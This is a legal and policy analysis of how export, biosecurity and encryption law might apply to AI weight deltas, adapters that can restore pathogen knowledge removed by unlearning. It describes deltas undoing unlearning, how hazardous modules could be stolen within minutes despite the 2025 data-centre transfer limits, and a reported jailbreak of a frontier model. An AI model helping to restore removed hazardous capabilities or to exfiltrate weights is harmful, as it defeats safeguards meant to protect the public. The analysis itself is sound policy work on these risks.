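A pathogen strain needs people who can grow, store and contain it, and the CDC had only 238 registered institutions to oversee at the end of 2017. A weight delta needs no laboratory, and one download can lead to any number of copies. The select agent rules exempt small amounts of some toxins on the sensible assumption that a tiny quantity can do only limited harm, but no number of copies of a file is small enough to be harmless.

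A digital gene sequence may be a better biological comparison for a delta. Select agent rules cover DNA and RNA molecules but not the sequence data that could be used to make them, and many dangerous sequences are in public databases. Other controls apply when someone turns the data into molecules. From July 2027, NIH-funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy, and from October 2027 they must also buy benchtop synthesis machines from such suppliers. Export law also covers some Federal Register-listed software for these machines if it can design and build working genetic elements from digital data.

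Models have no manufacturing step where a supplier could check the customer, so a rule on deltas would have to restrict the data itself. The select agent rules do not restrict data, although export law covers some unpublished technical information about pathogens.

Hazard is also harder to measure in AI models than in pathogens. In one plague test that Smith and colleagues describe, every mouse survived a weakened strain at more than 4,000 times the dose of the original strain that would kill half of them. Mice are imperfect stand-ins for people, but another laboratory can repeat the test. The standard tests for AI use multiple-choice questions, and a model can get some of them right by guessing well. Even a good test would not establish how low a model must score to count as safe.

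The CDC's exclusions are permanent unless someone restores the strain's virulence. That makes sense for the plague strains whose genetic loss is irreversible. An exclusion for a model should expire or depend on repeated testing, because attacks on models keep improving.

The select agent rules bind everyone, but the 2026 policy binds researchers, institutions and agencies through federal life-science funding, which leaves a different gap. Institutions that receive any of this funding must also look for risky projects that they fund in other ways and report them every year. Institutions that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. NIH (2026) likewise describes its laboratory biosafety rules as a condition of funding. Its draft replacement for those rules would cover more kinds of biohazard but would still be a condition of funding.

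Much AI research happens in companies that do not depend on such grants. The prohibition would not have covered OpenAI's test of gpt-oss because the test was computational, but a new policy that covered computational work could still miss it if the policy relied on grant conditions. The government acknowledges in the 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation. It also warns institutions without federal funds that ignoring the policy may affect their eligibility for government contracts. That warning could have some effect on AI companies that sell to the government, but not on an anonymous person uploading an adapter.

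### Complaints about delay and unclear rules

Scientists who want stricter oversight and scientists who fear the 2026 policy goes too far have both criticised it. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the dispute, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for tighter regulation but thinks this policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The article reports that officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

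The wording supports Lipsitch's concern. The policy prohibits research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but permits, after review, research that "could potentially" produce one. It describes potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts, but does not specify when that becomes a substantial risk. It also states the deadline for agencies to issue implementation guidance inconsistently, as 180 days in one place and 120 days in another.

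Older rules have similar problems. Entry 1C353 does not define "gene", and when someone asked the Commerce Department in March 2022 what the word meant there, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) took 18 months to reply. Officials would probably have at least as much trouble defining a weight delta, which comes in several formats.

Export licensing can also delay safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, describe AI companies that want foreign experts to test their models for biological risks. Sharing controlled information with such an expert can count as an export, even inside the United States. A licence can take a month or more, but companies often have only weeks for the whole evaluation. OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". Bloomfield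 and colleagues still see some value in the controls, because a company that might be liable for its model's output to foreign users has a reason to test the model.

The government replies that the new policy is simpler. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office, says the new policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with one clear standard and is not intended to impede basic or applied research. The policy also allows reviews within 30 days for emergencies and national security. A rule based on outcomes can also cover a new pathogen before anyone adds it to a list. These are reasonable arguments for the design, but they don't help a researcher determine whether the rule covers a particular experiment.

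The exclusion for weakened strains is much clearer. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* lists the agents and toxins with excluded forms, and anyone who applies for an exclusion gets a written decision they can challenge. Regulators could do the same for particular unlearned models, identified by their exact files.

Research on restoring deltas would need a faster process than a 90-day review of each experiment, since a team can train several deltas in an afternoon. One option is to approve a series of experiments at once, with conditions on storing and sharing the results. Bloomfield and colleagues note that export agencies can already issue multi-year authorisations for repeated transfers to named people, so there is a precedent.

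## The 2025 United States export rule on model weights

United States export law applies to information as well as goods, so it could in principle control a weight delta directly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that added the weights of the most advanced closed AI models to its export control list. The department abandoned the rule in May, when most companies were due to start complying. The rule does not name adapters or unlearning deltas, and it is often unclear how the rule treats them.

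### Items, technology and publication

The Export Administration Regulations apply to "items", which may be goods, software or technology. The department's control list puts each type of sensitive item under a code, such as 1C353 for genetic elements. Sending a listed item abroad may require a licence, depending on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. Exceptions cover some routine or low-risk exports.

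Technology has a broad meaning here. DTSA, a Defense Department agency, reproduces the official wording in its *Technology Definitions*, which defines technology as "information necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use,'" or upkeep of an item. This information can take any form, including conversations, photographs, formulae, tables and design files.

Many entries cover only "required" technology, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for the performance or characteristics that put an item on the list. For a controlled machine tool, this would include the manual's pages on reaching the controlled precision but not those on painting the casing. The proposed version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* listed "peculiarly responsible" among the terms to be defined, but the list in the bureau's 2016 final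 rule omits it.

The export regulations usually don't apply to published information. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology or software counts as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on an open website. An author can also send unpublished data or algorithms to foreign co-authors, or to researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends to publish the material.

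There are exceptions for some encryption software and for firearms. A file for making a gun stays controlled even on the open internet if it is ready to load into a machine tool or a 3D printer.

Giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*. This is called a deemed export. Object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is exempt, so the legal category of weights matters to any laboratory with foreign staff. The 2025 rule classified weights as technology, although people can't read them any more than they can read object code.

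### Entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was mostly about advanced chips. It also created entry 4E091, which covered "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'".

The bureau reasoned that a rival who knew a model's design still could not use the model without its weights, and that anyone with the weights could more easily remove its safeguards. Someone who stole the weights even once could send copies anywhere.

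Exporters needed a licence for every destination. The bureau would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in those places could receive weights under a licence exception with security conditions. Their permanent regular employees could work with the weights regardless of nationality, but a visiting student or a short-term outside tester might not have qualified.

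The rule defined parameters as "any value learned during training". Operations were the calculations in pretraining and all later training, including fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting data. For a simple network with N weights trained on D pieces of data, the rule gave the formula

operations = 6 × N × D

Each weight accounts for two operations when the network processes a token and four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the weights. By this formula, training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens would use about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained for Deep Ignorance used about 2.3 × 10²², roughly 1/4,400 of the threshold.

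The bureau treated the number of training operations as a rough proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures. That number is a poor proxy for hazard, because a protein model trained on dangerous viruses could fall far below the threshold, while a huge model trained on data with all biology filtered out would be above it.

Entry 4E091 excluded published weights. The bureau judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no such model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

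A second exclusion set a threshold at the number of training operations needed to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. The bureau argued that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. The threshold would rise as open models improved. If open models trail closed ones in general ability by about as much as AISI found in cybersecurity, 4E091 would have covered a typical closed model for less than a year.

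### How much fine-tuning the rule allowed

The rule also applied to foreign models trained on chips subject to American export law. A note kept such a model controlled after someone had "further trained or modified" it, for example by fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits). The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the model stayed controlled even if this later work used uncontrolled chips. Without the note, a foreign developer might have argued that compressing a model to 4 bits per weight created a new, uncontrolled file.

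Fine-tuned versions of public models stayed outside the entry unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the moving threshold from the second exclusion, whichever was higher. The bureau's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, which looks like a mistake.

A similar limit applied to data centres that the bureau had approved to receive large numbers of chips. Their operators needed permission to train a covered model outside the listed places, or to train one for a cloud customer based outside them. They could fine-tune a covered model without permission if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of the operations used in the model's original training.

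Restoring a hazardous capability takes far less training than the 25% limit allowed. A 25% allowance would have been about 450 times as large as the longest fine-tuning run in Deep Ignorance. The limit was probably meant to stop companies from passing off a largely new training run as fine-tuning, and it would do that, but it would not stop anyone from making a delta that restores a hazardous capability.

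### An adapter for a closed model

The rule allows a Brazilian company, for example, to fine-tune a closed American model on its own invoices in an approved data centre in Brazil, although Brazil is not one of the listed places. To then keep a copy of the adapter on its own computers, the company needs a licence only if the adapter counts as parameters for the covered model.

The rule's wording suggests that it covers adapters. The numbers in an adapter are values learned during training, and the definition covers "any value", with no minimum quantity. They are also of little use without the model the adapter was made for. Using very few operations to train the adapter does not exempt it, because the threshold applies to the model's whole training history.

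On the other hand, the adapter is useless on its own. The bureau justified the entry by what a thief could do with a complete set of weights, and the adapter would not let anyone run the American model. Read literally, "any value" would require a licence for even a single number from the model, which the bureau is very unlikely to have intended.

The rule's wording suggests that it covered both the invoice adapter and an adapter that restores pathogen knowledge to a closed model, but its purpose suggests that it was meant to cover only the second. Because the rule did not distinguish between adapters by what they do, a cautious lawyer would have asked the bureau for a ruling in either case.

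The argument that a plain delta falls outside the rule because no model learned its values is weak. An adapter's numbers come directly from training, whereas a plain delta's come from subtracting one set of weights from another. But rounding also produces values that no model learned, and the bureau kept rounded versions of foreign models under control. It would be strange to treat subtraction differently.

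Controlling every delta would also have obstructed safety fixes. A developer might discover that a model it had already licensed to a foreign customer gives too much help with pathogens, and want to send an unlearning delta. Restricting that delta would not keep the hazardous capability from the customer, who already has the original model.

eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* contains an exception for "software updates (bug fixes)" that could cover safety fixes to model weights. But the 2025 rule was inconsistent about whether TSU applied to weights. The bureau's introduction described the new AI exception as the only one available, while an amended section on licence exceptions seemed to leave part of TSU open. Any replacement rule should explicitly let developers send safety fixes to customers who lawfully hold the model.

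### An adapter for a public model

An adapter for a public model was almost always outside 4E091, regardless of what the adapter did. The longest fine-tuning run in Deep Ignorance used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by the rule's formula, roughly one two-millionth of the limit. A developer could have sold an adapter that restored a filtered capability privately to a foreign buyer without a licence under this entry. Other rules might still have applied, because an unpublished file is subject to export law even when no entry lists it. Part 744 of the regulations restricts exports by end use and end user, so a seller who knew that the buyer was developing a biological weapon could not have relied on the exclusion from 4E091.

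The exclusion covers a "model derived from" a published model, and an adapter is arguably not a model. On that reading, an exporter could send the merged model freely but might need a licence for the much smaller adapter. That result would make little sense, and it would arise only if the public model had itself been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

A provision on synthetic training data creates more serious doubt. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the exporter had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were secret, the exporter also had to count the operations used to train it.

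Someone might fine-tune a small public model on unpublished answers from a closed model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. The fine-tuning itself takes little compute. But if the operations used to train the closed model count towards the fine-tuning limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵, the total is four times the limit, and an adapter of a few megabytes needs a licence.

The entry did not settle whether this reading was correct. It is plausible because the adapter may have picked up abilities from the closed model. However, the limit refers to "additional training operations", and training the closed model was arguably not additional training of the public one. This reading would also have covered many harmless adapters made from a chatbot's private answers.

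Publishing any of these adapters, even one for a closed model, would have ended export control over it. Emailing the file to one colleague in Brazil might have required a licence, but posting it publicly would not have. The eCFR's definition of "published" does not mention the owner's permission, so a thief who posted stolen weights might arguably have ended export control over them, though other laws would still have applied.

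A rule modeled on the firearms exception could close this gap by keeping export controls on adapters that are ready to load into a named model and restore a specified hazardous capability, even after someone posts them. It would face the same objections about free speech and enforcement as a ban on open weights.

### An unlearning delta whose original is secret

Keeping the delta secret matters most when a developer keeps a hazardous model B in-house and publishes only an unlearned version U, because anyone who has the delta between them can turn U back into B. Assume that B is above the threshold.

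If 4E091 did not cover this file, the entry would have been ineffective. Any secret model can be written as its difference from a public file of the same length. An exporter could subtract a public model from the secret one, send the result abroad without a licence, and tell the recipient which public model to add back.

Existing law is another reason to treat the delta like the original. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, an act that releases technology "through use of 'access information' or otherwise" needs the same authorisation as exporting that technology. Access information includes passwords and decryption keys. The delta works much like a key, since it turns a file that everyone has into one that the developer keeps secret. Encryption law similarly covers activation tokens, which switch on a controlled function.

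An exporter could try to claim the exclusion for models derived from public ones, because the recipient starts with the published U and reaches B without additional training. But the exclusion was meant for people who build on public models, and here the developer made U from B. The entry did not define "derived", so a future rule should specify that it refers to how the developer made the model.

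The moving threshold is a bigger problem. Suppose the developer used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train B, and U becomes the most capable open-weight model in the world. The developer has some secret training methods, so a competitor using only published ones would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match U. The second exclusion then exempts every closed model trained with fewer than 3 × 10²⁶ operations, including B, so the delta that reconstructs B is no longer controlled either.

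The developer would have lost export protection for the hazardous original by publishing a safer version, because the exclusion compares models on general benchmarks. The WMDP experiments showed that unlearning barely changes scores on these benchmarks. The bureau assumed that nobody would steal a model if they could download an equally capable one, but a thief might want B for the knowledge that U lacks. A future rule could avoid this problem by comparing hazardous capabilities as well as general ones.

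### Pathogen knowledge as controlled technology

In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would formally rescind the rule and later replace it, and that it would not enforce it in the meantime, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The orders and drafts of 2026 deal with AI models separately. Apart from those, an exporter would have to check whether older parts of the control list cover a delta.

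Export law already covers some unpublished technology for developing or producing listed pathogens. A delta that contains such technology may need a licence regardless of the model's training compute.

Technology can take any form, so storing it in weights should not by itself free it from control. If someone fine-tunes a public model on unpublished instructions for producing a listed pathogen, and a user can retrieve the instructions by asking the model, the delta stores a controlled document in an unusual form, much as a compressed archive would.

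The concept of "required" technology also fits a delta better than a whole model, because most of a model has nothing to do with pathogens. A delta from narrow fine-tuning comes much closer to isolating the part responsible for the controlled knowledge, although it may also contain changes in tone, format and willingness to answer.

However, fine-tuning stores documents less reliably than an archive does. The model might reproduce the instructions correctly, confuse two procedures or invent a step. A delta that produces only plausible nonsense does not contain information necessary for making anything, even if every document used to train it was controlled.

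The source of the knowledge also matters. A delta that restores public viral sequences to a filtered protein model would mostly repackage published information. A delta that only stops a model from refusing requests contains no pathogen technology, even if it is useful to an attacker.

Biological technology controls therefore probably cover a delta that reliably reproduces unpublished production methods, and probably miss the other two.

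An exporter would struggle to find out which kind of delta they have. Li and colleagues could ask outside lawyers to check the WMDP questions against export controls, but nobody can read a delta, so the exporter would have to load it into a model and try to extract controlled information. If this worked, showing the answers to a foreign colleague in the same office could be a deemed export. A sensible precaution would be to treat a delta as controlled whenever its training documents were, until testing gives good reason to think otherwise.

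### The six-month test for stolen weights

The 2025 rule also set security standards for approved data centres that stored covered weights. Operators had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. They had to work out how much data each interface needed to send for its legitimate purpose, monitor the flow and cap it at that level. If the weights could be sent out through an interface in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface and had to secure it against attempts to extract the model.

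For a model of one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, the six-month rate is easy to calculate. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the rate is

10¹² ÷ 15,800,000 ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

The stricter requirement would not have applied to an interface slower than about 63 kilobytes a second. The table shows how long files of different sizes would take to transfer out at that rate.

| File | Size | Time |
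|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1 terabyte | 6 months |
| Compressed chat delta for Llama-3.1-8B | 3 gigabytes | 13 hours |
| One removable GRAM module, such as virology | 100 megabytes | 26 minutes |
| Rank-4 adapter for GPT-3 | 35 megabytes | 9 minutes |

Under the standard, an operator had months to notice the theft of a complete model, but a thief could take a hazardous module within an hour. For a 100-megabyte file to take six months, the interface would have to send no more than about six bytes a second, or one or two short words. A chatbot normally answers a single user faster than that.

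The meaning of "parameters" again determines whether the rule required anything so strict. If a hazardous adapter counted as model weights, almost every interface that could reach it would have needed the tighter access restrictions. Otherwise, the safeguards for weights would not have covered the adapter, which was the easiest file to steal.

Treating every adapter as model weights would also have been awkward for cloud companies that store thousands of small adapters for different customers. Operators had to keep covered weights on devices that held no other organisation's data, which is reasonable for one enormous model but difficult for so many small ones.

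A developer would do better to keep a hazardous delta encrypted on a machine that no customer-facing interface can reach. Monitoring total outgoing data would help very little, because an interface running at 63 kilobytes a second sends about 5.5 gigabytes a day, and a 100-megabyte module would be less than 2% of that.

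## Encryption export controls and the question of code as speech

The 2025 rule left unclear whether a small file that changes a model needs the same licence as the model. The export rules on encryption are clearer on a similar question. Manufacturers sometimes ship a product with its strong encryption switched off and later sell the customer a key that switches it on. American law treats the locked product, the key and the unlocked product separately.

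Encryption export controls also led to the best-known court cases on whether the government may require a licence to publish code. A law against publishing certain weight deltas would face the same free-speech challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

### Keys that unlock a product

Entry 5A002.a of the Commerce Department's control list covers products that use strong encryption to keep data confidential. Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a product is outside this entry if nobody can use its encryption, or if the encryption needs a key that nobody has entered yet. BIS calls unlocking the encryption "cryptographic activation". Under its definition, the manufacturer must supply the mechanism, which must be tied to a single copy of the product or a single customer. Examples are digitally signed certificates and licence keys based on serial numbers.

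Entry 5A002.b covers the keys as "cryptographic activation tokens". A token converts a product outside the encryption controls into one that 5A002.a covers, or adds controlled encryption to a product already on the list. Entry 5D002.b covers software that does the same, and 5E002.b covers technology that does so. The 2025 rule classified model weights as technology.

Suppose a company sells an office in Brazil a router whose encryption is locked. Because it is locked, the router is outside 5A002.a. A year later the office buys a licence key, a short string of characters that contains no encryption method and does nothing without the router. The rules control the key anyway because it unlocks the router's encryption. Once the office enters the key, the rules control the router too.

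An unlearned model is like the locked router, and a restoring delta is like the key. A rule on this pattern would let the unlearned model be exported freely but control both the delta and the model produced by adding it. By contrast, the clause on weakened pathogen strains covers only the restored organism. Being useless on its own would not be a reason to exempt an adapter, because the token rule covers licence keys, which are also useless on their own.

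Whether the rules control a key depends on what it unlocks. A key that converts an uncontrolled product does not count as a controlled token if the unlocked product would qualify for the mass-market exemption. By the same logic, a delta that turns a public unlearned model back into its public original would need no licence, because anyone can already download the original.

### Weak locks

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a product stays under 5A002.a if its activation does not use a secure mechanism, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the controls with a weak activation lock. An earlier wording of the entry, which the Bureau quotes in a separate note, did not mention this condition.

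Encryption export controls treat a product with dormant encryption like one with active encryption, unless the dormant encryption can be turned on only through a secure mechanism such as an activation token. Most unlearned models would fail an equivalent test because they are so easy to retrain, and a regulator following this approach would treat them like the hazardous originals from the start. The regulator would therefore have to test the unlearned model first and consider the delta only if the model resisted retraining.

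### Products that accept outside encryption

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls a product's interface an "open cryptographic interface" if a customer or another party can use it to insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. An interface is not open if the manufacturer has to sign the added code first, or if it offers a fixed set of encryption methods that nobody can change. General-purpose interfaces that accept any kind of add-on and contain no encryption themselves are also not open.

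The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC* requires exporters to submit a product for classification if it has an open interface or encryption that the user can easily change.

An open-weight model would be an extreme case of an open interface, because anyone can add an adapter and the developer cannot require a signature when users control the software that loads it. A rule against such openness would therefore cover every open-weight model. The exemption for general-purpose interfaces suggests a more sensible limit. Ordinary software for loading adapters would stay exempt because it works equally well with a translation adapter and a virology adapter. A base model released with an empty slot for a virology module, as a developer could do with GRAM, would be closer to what the encryption rule covers.

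### Keys have one maker

A router's manufacturer knows which product each key unlocks and who bought it, and can refuse to issue another. But anyone with a public base model and suitable data can make a delta that restores a hazardous capability. That delta works on every copy of the model, while a leaked key may unlock only one router.

The official definition of activation would therefore miss most restoring deltas, because an outsider's adapter does not come from the manufacturer, and the developer's own unlearning delta is not tied to one copy or one customer. The definition fits best when a developer encrypts a removable module separately for each approved laboratory, but even then, anyone who obtained the decrypted module could use it.

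A government could drop both conditions, but the rule on keys is enforceable because of them. A manufacturer that issues every key is the kind of chokepoint Khawam thinks export controls need, but adapters that thousands of people could make at home have no equivalent.

The encryption controls on cryptanalytic items are a better fit for deltas made by outsiders. These items are tools for defeating encryption to recover passwords, keys or protected text, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defines them by their function, regardless of who made them. A similar rule could cover any file designed to restore a specified hazardous capability to a model, including an outsider's adapter.

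The definition of cryptanalytic items excludes functions limited to protecting computers from damage or intrusion. Copying that exemption for weight deltas would be difficult because a delta that a safety team makes to test a model's safeguards may be identical to one an attacker would make. The exemption would have to depend on how the team stores and shares the file.

### Encryption source code today

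In the late 1990s, an American needed a licence to post strong encryption source code online but could send a printed book of the same code abroad without one. The government largely abandoned this position in January 2000.

Publicly available encryption source code and its corresponding object code are now outside the export regulations. The exception is for "non-standard cryptography", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. Anyone who publishes source code for such a method must email the government its web address or a copy, and do so again whenever the encryption changes. Until March 2021, publishers of standard encryption also had to send this notice.

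The government therefore learns where unusual encryption code is, but the publisher needs no permission. A notice for deltas could name the base model, the web address and the intended effect, and would take researchers a few minutes. It would help identify files worth testing, but it would not stop someone who wanted to spread a hazardous adapter. People might also have copied the file before any official read the notice.

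### Bernstein and Junger

The book exemption reflected the government's position in the 1990s. The government stated in its regulations that it controlled encryption software for its ability to encrypt, not for any ideas it conveyed. Two academics challenged the regulations in court.

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. The State Department, which then ran these controls, told him he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, ruled two to one in his favour.

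The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Courts accept prior restraints only with strong protections for the speaker. Under these rules, officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security and foreign policy, there was no time limit once an application reached the president, and no court could review a refusal. The majority emphasised that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive or decide whether object code, which people can hardly read, is protected.

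The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein ruling later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, the rehearing never happened, and the lawsuit ended in 2003 without another appeals decision. The withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent anywhere, though it is often cited as settling that code is speech.

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The trial judge ruled against him because the programs were mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

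Because the export rules had just changed, the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether they were lawful. It said courts should account for the code's function by applying intermediate scrutiny. This test allows a restriction if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

A restriction on code passed this test the following year in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. The magazine *2600* had posted DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting DeCSS because the order targeted what the program did. *Corley* is a closer precedent for restoring deltas than *Bernstein* or *Junger* because DeCSS, like a restoring delta, was a small file that unlocked something people already had.

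### Files for printed guns

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation, published files for 3D printing a plastic pistol called the Liberator. Users downloaded them about 100,000 times within days. The State Department told the group to take the files down because the group might have exported technical data about weapons without permission.

The group sued in 2015 and asked for a temporary order that would let it publish the files while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit appeals court refused, two to one, in 2016. The majority reasoned that waiting would harm the group only temporarily, whereas files published during the case would stay online forever even if the government later won. It expressly declined to decide whether publishing them was protected speech. The dissenting judge thought that it was, and that the government was imposing a prior restraint.

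The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change because the State Department had not followed proper procedure. This ruling did not rest on the First Amendment either. In 2020 the government moved many firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The move came with the provision that keeps ready-to-print gun files controlled even after publication. The Ninth Circuit let the transfer go ahead in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions under ordinary administrative law.

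None of these rulings settled whether the government can bar people from publishing functional files for anyone to download. A similar provision for hazardous adapters could therefore fail a free speech challenge.

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would help a government that wanted to stop the release of a delta, because published weights, like gun files, cannot be recalled. But courts apply that reasoning to temporary orders, and it depends on the government having a plausible case that publication would cause serious harm. That case would be weak for an adapter that any hobbyist could remake for $50.

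### Whether weights are speech

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The older cases can support either side. The courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected code because people write and read it to exchange ideas. A training program produces weights, and people do not read them for ideas. But a language model learns from human writing and produces text, so it is more closely connected to ordinary speech than an encryption program is.

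Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict the transfer of weights because they enable dangerous capabilities, regardless of any message. It notes that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is much more expressive.

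Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and have a good claim to count as "pure speech" themselves. If they do, restrictions on them would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. The article concedes that this view is contestable and that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems if they were careful about what they regulated.

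The argument from function seems stronger for weights in general, because a court can accept that people sometimes communicate with weights and still uphold a restriction on what the weights do. The argument is harder to apply when a model's dangerous function is to explain something, because restricting a model for giving good answers about pathogens comes close to restricting the answers.

Free speech is only one of the legal obstacles. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. The digital rights group CDT (2024) told NTIA that policies on open models might need tailoring to satisfy the First Amendment.

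### Deltas compared with source code

At first sight, a delta is a weaker candidate for protection as speech than source code. A programmer can learn a method by reading source code, while a list of 131,072 numbers from an adapter means nothing to a human reader. People also usually use an adapter to change how a machine behaves.

An unreadable file can still raise a question of free speech. Nobody can read a compressed copy of a novel or the groove of a vinyl record, but a ban on either would plainly raise that question. Whether people use a file to convey something to other people matters more than whether they can read it.

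Researchers do learn from deltas. For example, outsiders who compared models from before and after the unlearning method RMU was applied traced a significant part of its effect to added noise. They could not have learned this from one complete set of weights, so a delta can be a better means of scientific communication than the model it modifies. That gives its publisher a respectable claim to protection as speech. The claim is weaker than a programmer's claim for source code, because readers usually have to run experiments on the numbers before they learn anything.

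The strength of a free-speech claim depends on the kind of delta. A delta that only stops a model refusing requests works much like a licence key, and a court could easily see it as functional. A delta trained on scarce expert documents stores information that the model can later put into words, so its publisher could argue that it is closer to a book. Regulators have more reason to control this second kind, though it may be harder to restrict legally. People can remake the first kind cheaply, so banning it achieves little even if the ban is lawful.

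A rule on deltas would have a better chance in court if it applied only to files that work on a named model and measurably restore a specified hazardous capability. It should leave researchers free to publish their methods, their scores and summaries of which layers changed. A ban on every unlearning delta would also cover files that add nothing to what is already public, and the government would struggle to justify suppressing them.

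### Protections for a licensing scheme

Vagle argues that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. This precaution is sensible because a scheme without those protections could collapse at once, as the encryption rules nearly did, if a court later decides that weights are speech. The protections would help applicants who need a quick and fair answer even if a court decides that weights are not speech.

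The usual standard comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Together with later cases, it suggests four protections for a scheme covering weights:

- The law sets clear criteria, so that officials cannot refuse a licence simply because they dislike the applicant or the work.
- Officials decide within a short, fixed period.
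- A court can review a refusal promptly.
- The government has to justify a refusal, instead of the applicant having to prove that publication is safe.

Current American practice falls well short on the first. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the Trump administration has not released its framework for AI models, so it is unclear even which models it covers. Export law is poorly suited to the third, because Congress exempted most export decisions from ordinary court review, although people can still bring constitutional claims.

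Criteria for deltas would need to be especially precise. "Could assist a weapons programme" is too vague. A score on a named test, measured on a named base model, would let a researcher check a file before applying for a licence and would give a court a definite standard to review.

Deadlines create a harder problem. If officials miss one and the law treats their silence as approval, a hazardous delta becomes public and nobody can recall it. If the law treats silence as refusal, officials can block a harmless paper by doing nothing, which the protections are meant to prevent. *Freedman* allows a brief hold on publication while the government goes to court. A similar hold for deltas could last a few weeks, but the government would need people who can test a delta in that time.

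## The 2026 American and Chinese export measures on AI models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told a single company, Anthropic, that two of its models needed an export licence. In October China's government proposed export controls on any model above certain thresholds. Weight deltas fit neither approach well, because a file that changes a model is not a named product and is rarely a large model itself.

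### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The requirement applied even inside the United States, to anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

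*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, in Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. This started the dispute. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the test had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models shared.

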